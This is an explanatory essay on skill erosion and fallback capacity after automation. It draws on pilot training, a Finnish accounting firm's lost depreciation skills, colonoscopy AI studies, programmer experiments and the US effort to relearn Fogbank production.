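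The pandemic caused a different kind of gap, because many pilots stopped flying altogether when airlines grounded much of their fleets in 2020, as in the 1971 experiment. That experiment suggests they would have returned with fair hand-eye skills but rusty procedures. They could also be expected to relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them, since *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills* (Wijlens, 2019) found that 38 novices did so with a control skill.

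The FAA's 2022 guidance asks airlines to plan for pilots to regain proficiency after short and long absences. Pilots away long enough to need requalification should get simulator training in basic skills, manual flying and instrument flying. This retraining would hide much of the skill loss, so accident figures from the recovery are a poor measure of how much pilots had forgotten.

### Why aviation can keep this fallback

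On flight 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. A pilot cannot relearn manual flying in that time, so airlines have to keep pilots in practice for every flight. The FAA expects pilots to be able to fly by hand at any moment, and for a whole flight if necessary.

Aviation can meet this demand, if imperfectly, partly because two trained pilots are already in the cockpit. The airline pays them whether or not the autopilot works, so it need not find fallback staff in an emergency. Pilots must also keep their licences and ratings valid, which stops an airline from quietly dropping their training to save money. In simulators, pilots can practise failures too dangerous to create in the air, with an instructor who can judge the result.

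The task is also small and well defined. When the autopilot fails, the crew has to fly one aircraft to one runway, usually within hours, and engineers can repair the system before the next flight. Even airlines would find it harder to give up the autopilot permanently, because some airspace procedures require it.

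## An accounting firm that removed its automated software

In 2015, a Finnish accounting firm removed its fixed-asset software to simplify its computer systems. Airlines regularly test their pilots in case the autopilot fails, but the firm had no such test for the staff who used the software. When clients and the tax agency started asking questions, the firm found out what its staff could no longer do.

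Rinta-Kahila and colleagues came across the case by accident. In November 2016 they were interviewing the firm's staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants told them they were struggling with work the software used to do. The researchers kept returning until 2020, and their 2023 article draws on 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the software vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms. They call the firm AccComp and give its staff invented names. Such cases are rarely published, and Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, that organisations are usually reluctant to share their failures.

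AccComp had nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. The unit in the study did the accounts of other companies, including energy companies with large and complicated assets.

### Two sets of depreciation figures

When a company buys a machine, it spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. Finnish companies often calculate this in two ways, according to *Posting depreciation differences*, a help page for Microsoft's business software. In the ledger, they commonly enter the same amount every year (straight-line depreciation), and alongside it they calculate a percentage of the remaining value (declining-balance depreciation). For tax, companies can deduct at most 25% a year on machinery, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *Purchase prices of assets, deducted fully or through depreciation*.

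Suppose a client buys a machine for €64,000, plans to use it for eight years, and claims the full 25% for tax.

| Year | Planned depreciation | Tax depreciation | Difference to record | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8,000 | €16,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| 2 | €8,000 | €12,000 | €4,000 | €12,000 |
| 3 | €8,000 | €9,000 | €1,000 | €13,000 |
| 4 | €8,000 | €6,750 | −€1,250 | €11,750 |

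According to *Company tax return in Finland*, by the accounting firm Azets, a company cannot deduct more depreciation for tax than it has recorded as an expense in its accounts. To deduct €16,000 in the first year, the client must therefore record the extra €8,000 as a separate entry, called the depreciation difference. An accountant who doesn't know about this entry can get the ordinary depreciation right and still leave a €12,000 gap between the accounts and the tax figures after two years.

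When planned depreciation exceeds the tax limit, the company keeps the excess "on the shelf" for a later year and reports it on a separate form. A company may also claim less than the maximum. The law and the tax agency's guidance gave accountants little practical help in matching the two sets of figures, so they learned mostly by doing it. Errors may not show for years, by which time they are hard to trace. The accountants are also legally responsible for the tax reports. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018), misconduct can lead to a tax increase for the company or, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

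### Seven years of reliable software

Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand, using a module attached to a general business system that did not fit Finnish rules. When the firm replaced that system, it added a specialised program for fixed assets. (The 2018 paper dates the program to about 2005, the later article to 2008.) The program followed fixed rules and used no machine learning (Rinta-Kahila, 2024, *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*).

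Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The program then calculated both sets of figures, recorded the difference and produced a report laid out like the tax agency's own form. It also supplied ready-made answers to questions the tax agency was likely to ask. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed.

The vendor had also tried to help users understand the work. Users could press F1 for an explanation of each procedure, and they could extract a spreadsheet showing how the program had reached a figure. The vendor ran training courses too. AccComp appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended the outside courses and taught the others what had changed.

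The program almost never made a mistake, so the accountants came to trust it. Questions from the tax agency, once routine, nearly stopped. Sue, who had worked at the firm for 15 years, told the researchers that there had been no danger because the program worked.

This trust changed how the accountants worked. They rarely opened the program's explanations, because knowing how it reached a figure made no difference to their daily work. They also stopped keeping up with tax law. Amy, who had joined around the time the program arrived, often stopped paying attention during internal training because the vendor would build any new rule into the software anyway. The accountants sent reports to the tax agency without checking them, and when the agency asked something, Mary, another accountant, pasted in the program's answer without thinking much about it.

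AccComp encouraged the other accountants to attend the outside courses but required only the key user to go, and it never assessed what anyone knew about fixed assets. One person therefore had most of the firm's up-to-date knowledge of the subject.

The accountants lacked skills for different reasons. Sue had done the work before 2008 and forgotten parts of it. Amy had handled ordinary depreciation but, according to the 2018 paper, had never done the full job without the program, so she had never learned the difficult parts, a problem known as never-skilling.

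### Why the loss fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with four feedback loops. They begin with a tedious, difficult task, whose burden an accountant can reduce in two ways. She can work through the task attentively until, after some months or years, she is skilled enough to find it easier. Or she can let the software do it, which removes the burden the same day. Each way is a balancing loop, because the burden prompts a response that reduces it.

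The other two loops make the problem grow. In the first, reliance makes the accountant complacent, so she pays less attention and her skill declines. The task becomes harder for her to do without the software, which gives her more reason to rely on it. In the second, the software frees time and the unit's results improve, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and the accountants pay still less attention.

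The model implies that software that explains itself can make people rely on it more. The researchers argue that this happened at AccComp, because the accountants felt they could look up the reasoning if they ever needed it. People learn something from an explanation when they open it, but if they don't, having it available may only make them more comfortable not knowing the reasoning.

"Complacency" may be a little unfair to the staff. Amy told the researchers that people were too busy to look into things unless they had to, and checking a program that was nearly always right would have taken time and brought her no reward. The loops operate the same way even if everyone is responding sensibly to what they are rewarded for, in which case telling people to pay more attention probably won't help much.

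The researchers built the loops from the same interviews that the loops are meant to explain, so the case illustrates the model but cannot confirm it. They also presented the model to four people at two other accounting companies, who had read a summary beforehand. These four found it convincing, which is evidence that practitioners recognise the problem, but their agreement doesn't show how fast skill declines or whether complacency contributes more than lack of practice.

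### The step nobody knew about

In 2015 senior managers decided to run all accounting on one general system because they wanted a standard platform. They had no complaint about the fixed-asset program, but they did not realise how much work it did or how heavily the accountants depended on it. The new system had no functions specific to fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

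Before the change, the accountants could request the features they needed. Managers passed over some of their requests, but the accountants also could not ask for everything they needed, because they did not know everything the old program did. According to Sue, the people planning the system decided to leave out something that had been described as a "luxury feature". It turned out to be the function that recorded the depreciation difference.

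This seems to me the most useful detail in the case.

When a firm asks its staff what a system does, they will list what they have noticed. They are most likely to leave out the steps the system did so reliably that nobody had to think about them.

AccComp had the right to drop the software, but doing so also drove away the person it most needed. The key user was unhappy about the change and soon left, so the firm lost even the limited fallback it had.

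The spreadsheets seemed to work at first. Then the tax agency and several clients asked why the balance sheets did not match, and the firm discovered that nobody had been recording the depreciation differences. Amy said the accountants had not known that the program did this, or that anyone needed to. The 2018 paper and the 2023 article differ on how long the problem went unnoticed. In the 2023 article, the questions came some months after the change. In the 2018 paper, Sue recalls a delay of a year, and the researchers write that the entries had been missing for two years. In every version, outsiders received wrong figures before the firm knew it had a problem.

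One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures now. The accountants could not fix them, so the firm hired consultants from the vendor whose program it had just dropped. The consultants traced the missing differences with a spreadsheet model and produced correct tax reports. Donna, another accountant, believed that AccComp would otherwise have faced sanctions.

### Relearning the work

The accountants asked for the missing functions to be added to the new system. Managers at first refused, saying that accountants should have this knowledge themselves. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked where a number in a tax report came from and was surprised to be told that it came from the old program's report.

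The staff therefore started with old client records, which they could still open in an offline version of the program, and compared those figures with their own. They also copied the program's tax forms into spreadsheets and tried to work backwards to the rules. This solved some of the simpler cases. For the rest, they studied the law and the program's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the tax rules.

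AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time with compulsory attendance. It had them write manuals as they learned, so that the knowledge would not depend on one person again. Sue had mostly done general accounting, with some fixed-asset work. She now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change.

By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, though the researchers do not say that they had fully recovered. This suggests that a handful of people need at least a year to rebuild such skills under good conditions. These people were already qualified accountants, the law was public, courses existed, and the firm's old records gave them years of correct examples to copy. A firm without such records would have found it much harder to work out its mistakes.

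The vendor mattered most while AccComp's staff were still learning. Clients and the tax agency would not wait a year for correct figures, so AccComp bought the skill from the vendor. This was possible because the vendor was still in business and other customers were still paying it to keep up with the tax rules. If AccComp had dropped the program because the vendor had failed or the two had fallen out, it might not have had this help. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that a vendor in this position gains bargaining power, since the customer can't check its work or easily leave.

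### Whether automating was a mistake

John, the accountants' team leader, was deeply frustrated that the firm had removed the program without an equivalent replacement. He saw some good in having to understand the work again, but told the researchers that margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for so much manual labour. Rinta-Kahila reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard.

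He may be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program saved 1,500 hours a year for seven years and the recovery took 4,000 hours. The firm would still be 6,500 hours ahead, before counting any damage to its reputation. The researchers give no real figures for the hours saved or lost, so we can't tell from this case whether AccComp should have automated less. There is stronger reason to question how the firm removed the program. If AccComp had run both systems on one year's accounts and compared the results, it would probably have found the missing entries before its clients did.

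Poor planning could instead explain the whole episode, since even skilled staff can overlook a function when they change systems. But skilled staff would probably have noticed the gap when they next prepared a tax report, and these accountants could not fix it even after others pointed it out.

The evidence that the staff once had the skill is weaker. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the skill loss themselves, and they described it from memory after the software had gone. Nobody had tested them before 2008, during the years of automation or afterwards. They also wanted the program back, which may have affected how they described working without it. The wrong balance sheets and the consultants' repairs are stronger evidence, but they show only that the staff lacked the skill in 2015, not how much of it they had before.

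A single firm also cannot show how often this happens. The researchers studied AccComp because something had gone wrong there, and they would have had little reason to write about a firm that dropped similar software without trouble. In 2018 they suggested comparing firms that had kept the same program with firms that had discontinued it, which would help to separate the effects of the software from those of a badly managed change.

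Once its accountants had begun to recover their skills, AccComp moved away from fully manual work. It tried to add automation to the new system for the more repetitive parts of the job, while expecting the team to understand the rest.

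## Doctors and programmers working without their AI tools

AccComp had no record of how well its accountants worked before automation. Hospitals keep better records of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and removes growths that might become cancer. Some hospitals and national registries record how often each doctor finds such growths, so researchers could compare doctors' unaided work before and after hospitals introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen.

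Studies of this kind concern three different problems: experts losing skills, newcomers never acquiring them, and people refusing to work without AI although they still could. People often cite these studies for one broad claim, that AI makes workers worse at their jobs. Training can restore or build skills, but people who refuse to work without AI may need better pay or some other inducement.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

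Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopy mainly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a growth that is not yet cancer but can turn into it. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers and deaths. But nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed, so a falling rate can mean either that doctors are missing more adenomas or that fewer patients have them.

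Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021, after which the date of each examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary and critique of the study, 19 doctors performed these 1,443 examinations, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, with an average of 28 years' experience.

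The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

If AI caused the decline, these experts got worse, though probably not through forgetting. The doctors never stopped doing unaided examinations, and three months is a short time in a career of 28 years. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the researchers suggested that regular exposure to AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. Zhou describes another experiment in which viewers' eyes moved less over colonoscopy videos when AI was marking the growths. A doctor used to those marks may search less actively on days without them. That habit might wear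 off in weeks, and would then add little to the time needed to take the work back.

### Objections to the Polish study

Zhou's main concern is that the patients seen before the change differed from those seen after it. Women made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one, and more of the later patients had sedation. The larger share of men cannot explain the fall in detection, because men are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the rate. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the fall in the odds of finding an adenoma grew slightly, from about 27% to 31%. But they could adjust only for what they had recorded, and Zhou notes that their paper leaves unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and existing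 trends as possible explanations.

According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, doctors in Poland found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI. They had found them in 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Across 44 trials that Zhou cites, by contrast, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Perhaps the AI did not help the Polish doctors, or they had become less careful even when using it. But something unrelated to AI may also have lowered detection in examinations both with and without it, and the three-point gap is small enough to be chance.

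The study also lacks data on withdrawal times, which are how long doctors take to pull the camera back out while inspecting the bowel. Doctors who hurry this step may miss more. If doctors did hurry, the cause could have been reliance on AI, which would make it part of the effect, or busier clinics that winter, which would have nothing to do with AI.

The study included only 19 doctors and too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately, so a handful of doctors could account for much of the fall. The doctors found adenomas in 25.7% of examinations overall, below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to departments that start with higher detection rates.

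Other measures did not clearly fall, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. The drop missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.071) because the counts were noisier. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they were so rare that the study could not have ruled out a fall of nearly half.

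### Studies in Norway and Japan

Two later publications found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, rather than adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

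| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after losing AI as before they had it. Three of the six found growths less often and three more often. But the 95% interval for the change in odds runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A 24% fall in the odds would have taken their rate from 28.3% to about 23%, so the Norwegian data are consistent with a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

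Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. On this account, the deterioration is temporary and disappears some time after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

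The Japanese results count against the timing explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that put AI in half its examination rooms, so examinations with and without AI continued side by side for three years. Detection without AI did not decline. The study covered more doctors and more examinations than the Polish one (53 and 4,712, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). But it took place at a single hospital, without random assignment, and three years of ordinary experience may have improved the doctors' skills enough to hide a loss caused by AI.

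AI raised the inexperienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate while it was on. Once it was off, their rate was not significantly different from before, although an average of 17 months had passed. Most of the apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, though this comparison did not adjust for differences between patients. AI therefore seems to have improved the doctors' results without teaching them much. Pedersen and colleagues had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI, so they could not tell whether such trainees would have learned more.

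### What a decisive trial would require

To settle whether AI makes experienced doctors worse, researchers would have to randomize doctors rather than patients. They would first record each doctor's unaided detection rate, then give AI to half the doctors for at least a year while the other half worked without it. Season, trends and changes in the patient population would affect both groups alike. At the end, the researchers would switch AI off for everyone, assign patients to doctors at random, and measure detection rates and withdrawal times. They would repeat these measurements a week, a month and six months later to distinguish a lapse of attention, which should pass quickly, from a lost skill.

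Such a trial would need many more than 19 doctors. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% probability takes about 820 examinations in each group if every examination is independent. They are not independent, because doctors differ widely. Before they used AI, the experienced Norwegians' rates ranged from 12% to 37%. If 5% of all the variation lies between doctors, which is an assumption, and each doctor performs 100 examinations, the number has to be multiplied by

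1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 ≈ 6.

That gives about 4,900 examinations and 49 doctors in each group. Comparing each doctor with their own earlier rate would reduce the number, perhaps considerably.

Withholding AI from half the doctors for a year would be defensible for now. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against using AI because the evidence that it prevents cancer or deaths was too uncertain. Zhou's department at Stanford tried an AI system for three months, saw no significant benefit and stopped using it.

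### Programmers learning something new

The best-known experiment on programmers concerns learning, although people often cite it as evidence that programmers are losing their skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They all had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution.

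Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, as Scientific American reports. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster at the two tasks on average, though all 26 of its members finished both and four of the others did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while a typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think much of the learning came from working through these errors, much as Bainbridge's plant operators learned by acting and watching the result. They consider the gap a problem for supervision, since people who check AI-written code need to be good at finding faults.

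How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
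| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. If the pattern of use caused these differences, programmers can work with AI and still learn. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more motivated or better at learning. The session lasted about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it at work the next week.

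Scientific American presented this experiment and the Polish one as evidence that relying on AI degrades the abilities of doctors and software engineers. But the programmers had no skill with Trio to lose. Although most were experienced, they risked never-skilling, because experts have to learn again whenever their tools change.

### Working code and missing understanding

A manager who sees only the finished work may not notice that the person who made it learned little. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. With the agent, students who had done badly on a background quiz produced code as accurate as that of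 students who had done well.

Students who used the agent scored much lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When all the students then had to extend the program without the agent, its former users did slightly better because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions had been equally accurate, the former agent users did worse. This last comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. The agent had affected who produced an accurate first version, so the comparison may match weaker students who had the agent with stronger students who did not.

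The experiment lasted one session and tested students' understanding of a particular program, not their general ability to program. A student who forgets the details of one program may still be able to write another. The experiment does show how an employer could have accurate software but no staff who could change it without AI.

Some experiments find no harm. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) mentions a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which access to a code generator did not damage learning. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. Those students had a teacher, however, and an employee using AI to meet a deadline may not. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that people in controlled experiments usually do better work with AI, while their ability without it stays the same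 or falls, depending heavily on how they use the tool. It also notes that nobody has shown AI to be eroding learning at scale, because companies' data on AI use do not record what people can do alone.

Medical trainees may also learn a faulty skill that looks like a real one. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call this "mis-skilling" in *AI as Teammate*, to distinguish it from never-skilling. They cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw none, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. Such trainees might be harder to retrain than complete beginners, since they would not know they needed retraining.

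There is less evidence on what experienced programmers can do alone after years of using AI. A July 2026 review by Margondai and colleagues found only industry usage data and programmers' own accounts. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey, developers said that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported practically no change in how often they solved hard problems independently. If Shen and Tamkin are right about how people learn to find faults, less time with the debugger is a bad sign. But the developers were describing their own habits, and they may have missed a loss of skill, as AccComp's accountants did while their software was working.

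### Developers who do not want to go back

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into a different obstacle. In early 2025 it had found that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. That August it began a new experiment with 57 developers, who submitted tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task.

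More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and told METR, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

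This made the experiment an unreliable measure of productivity. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most.

None of this shows that the developers had lost skill. They had a median of ten years' experience, and METR did not test whether they had become worse at working alone. If AI saves 18 hours on a task, it is sensible to avoid doing that task without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. METR believes the reluctance affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

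Reluctance could still slow an organisation that wanted to take programming back from AI. Even if it had enough skilled programmers, it might lose some when it announced that they would have to work without AI, as AccComp lost its key user. Employees have more to lose by refusing than METR's volunteers did, so fewer of them would probably leave. Those who stayed might not comply. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers got reliable results only after moving to another recruitment platform, where they could check participants' screen recordings.

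## Nuclear weapons production after the makers had left

METR's developers could still program without AI, even if some refused to. The US nuclear weapons complex had a harder problem in 2000, when it needed a material it had last made in the 1980s. The government had dismantled the factory, and nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Production had stopped rather than passed to machines, so the case shows what happens to fallback capacity when nobody uses it.

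### Tacit knowledge

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in the early 1970s, when he studied British scientists trying to build a new type of laser from a published design. None succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and even that was not always enough. Some scientists kept details from their rivals, but those who had built working lasers also didn't know everything that mattered. For example, one wire had to be short, and visitors who copied the layout of a working laser could get this right without anyone mentioning it.

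Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a broader definition of tacit knowledge, by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, that includes knowledge people could put into words but haven't. An organisation that still has its experts can ask them to write this knowledge down. If they can't put a skill into words, the organisation has to keep people practising it.

### The argument for uninvention

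*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as textbook physics. If design stops and no new generation learns from the old one, that knowledge disappears. A country that started again would then have to reinvent much of the technology rather than copy it. The paper calls this loss uninvention, which people often say is impossible because the physics is in the textbooks. It uses the term only in a qualified sense, since the textbooks would remain.

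Their evidence comes partly from the history of weapons programmes. In a summary for The Independent, they recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

Later programmes took longer, even with help. Los Alamos opened in spring 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of that bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists did not test their copy until August 1949. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it still took from January 1947 to October 1952 to test a bomb. These delays are weak evidence that tacit knowledge mattered, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the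 plutonium, which probably accounts for much of the time.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the veteran weapons designer James Frank accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer. Designers also rely on shared judgement, because senior colleagues review what junior ones propose.

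By the mid-1990s the weapons laboratories were worried about losing their designers' judgement. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so young designers could no longer learn by seeing their predictions fail. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the laboratories were compiling a secret archive of their know-how. Los Alamos scientists warned that without the archive, the country might be unable to maintain its weapons or restart production in 10 or 20 years.

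That period has passed, and the United States still maintains its weapons. This doesn't refute the warning, because the laboratories built the archive and kept employing designers. The laboratories also had an interest in giving the warning, since a laboratory about to lose its knowledge has a good case for more money. Spinardi (1998) notes in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that people's positions on how much tacit knowledge matters tend to match their interests.

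Some supporters of disarmament want states to lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a state has to take apart the whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and let the tacit knowledge erode, to make disarmament as hard as possible to reverse. An organisation that wants to be able to take a function back from AI has to protect much the same things.

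### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in several American warheads. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons plants, was starting to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead, and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated what went wrong. According to its report, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the makers had kept few records in the 1980s, almost all the expert staff had left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

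Unlike the accounting firm AccComp, NNSA recognised the danger at the start. It planned to open a new factory in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. In the meantime, it would experiment in the pilot plant and look for a substitute that was easier to make.

NNSA carried out none of this as planned. The factory was the first new manufacturing building at the site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA also imposed stricter safety requirements late in the project. The manager of the W76 programme could do little about the delays because he had no authority over construction. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved its funding to other weapons, and resumed only in 2004.

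NNSA dropped the substitute almost immediately because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had been through nuclear tests, and no one could prove with the computer models of the time that a substitute would work as well.

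| Step | Planned date | Actual or revised date |
|---|---|---|
| New factory starts work | March 2005 | About a year later |
| First refurbished warhead | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy starts replacing old warheads | April 2008 | Put back to April 2009 |

In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority across the laboratories and plants, in an effort called "Code Blue", but still missed its September deadline.

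Los Alamos explained the cause in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The old process had left a small impurity in the material, and a later production step depended on it. Nobody had documented the impurity, tested for it or controlled it. The new process purified the material more thoroughly, which made the product worse. Once the team understood the problem, it worked out how much of the impurity was needed, added that amount and monitored it.

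The original makers had apparently relied on the impurity without knowing it, as Collins's visitors relied on the short wire. Better records would not have explained its role, because the makers didn't know it had one. Former staff might have helped by insisting on the old method of purification, even if they couldn't say why it mattered. The new team came to understand this part of the process better than its inventors had.

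GAO put the cost of the episode at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby. Some accounts give $92 million because they count the substitute twice. The standby money went partly to maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble. The total was about 2% of the estimated cost of the W76 programme in 2008.

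In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe for Fogbank and called the difficulties normal for any new production line. It conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the task. NNSA's account and the claim that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank could both be true if it had the main steps on paper but lacked the knowledge needed to make them work.

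GAO blamed poor management as well as lost knowledge, noting that the factory opened late by almost exactly as long as the first warhead was delayed. NNSA had allowed two years for relearning, and it was producing good Fogbank by spring 2008, about two years after the factory opened. Its estimate was therefore roughly right, although meeting it took a crash effort. If the factory had opened on schedule, the lost knowledge might not have delayed the warheads.

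The rebuild took about eight years from the start of the refurbishment programme to the production of usable material. The United States could wait that long because its old warheads remained in service, and the Navy replaced ageing parts in some of them to cover the last year of the wait. A payroll office or a power grid has no stockpile of finished work to rely on during a rebuild.

### Restarting plutonium pit production

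Restoring the production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, has meant rebuilding a whole industry, whereas Fogbank needed one new factory. Between 1952 and 1989, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the pits in today's stockpile. It stopped after federal agents raided it over environmental crimes. For decades afterward, the United States made no pits for its stockpile except a small batch at Los Alamos between 2007 and 2011.

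The records of this work are much better than those for Fogbank. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes a vault in Denver that holds hundreds of boxes from Rocky Flats, containing laboratory notebooks, welding procedures, reports and technical drawings.

The restart of plutonium pit production has not been quick. A 2014 law required the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to make at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2025). When asked in October 2025 whether it had met the target, NNSA said the answer was classified. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress in April 2026 that Los Alamos had "just begun" making pits (Salem, 2026, in *EnergySec*).

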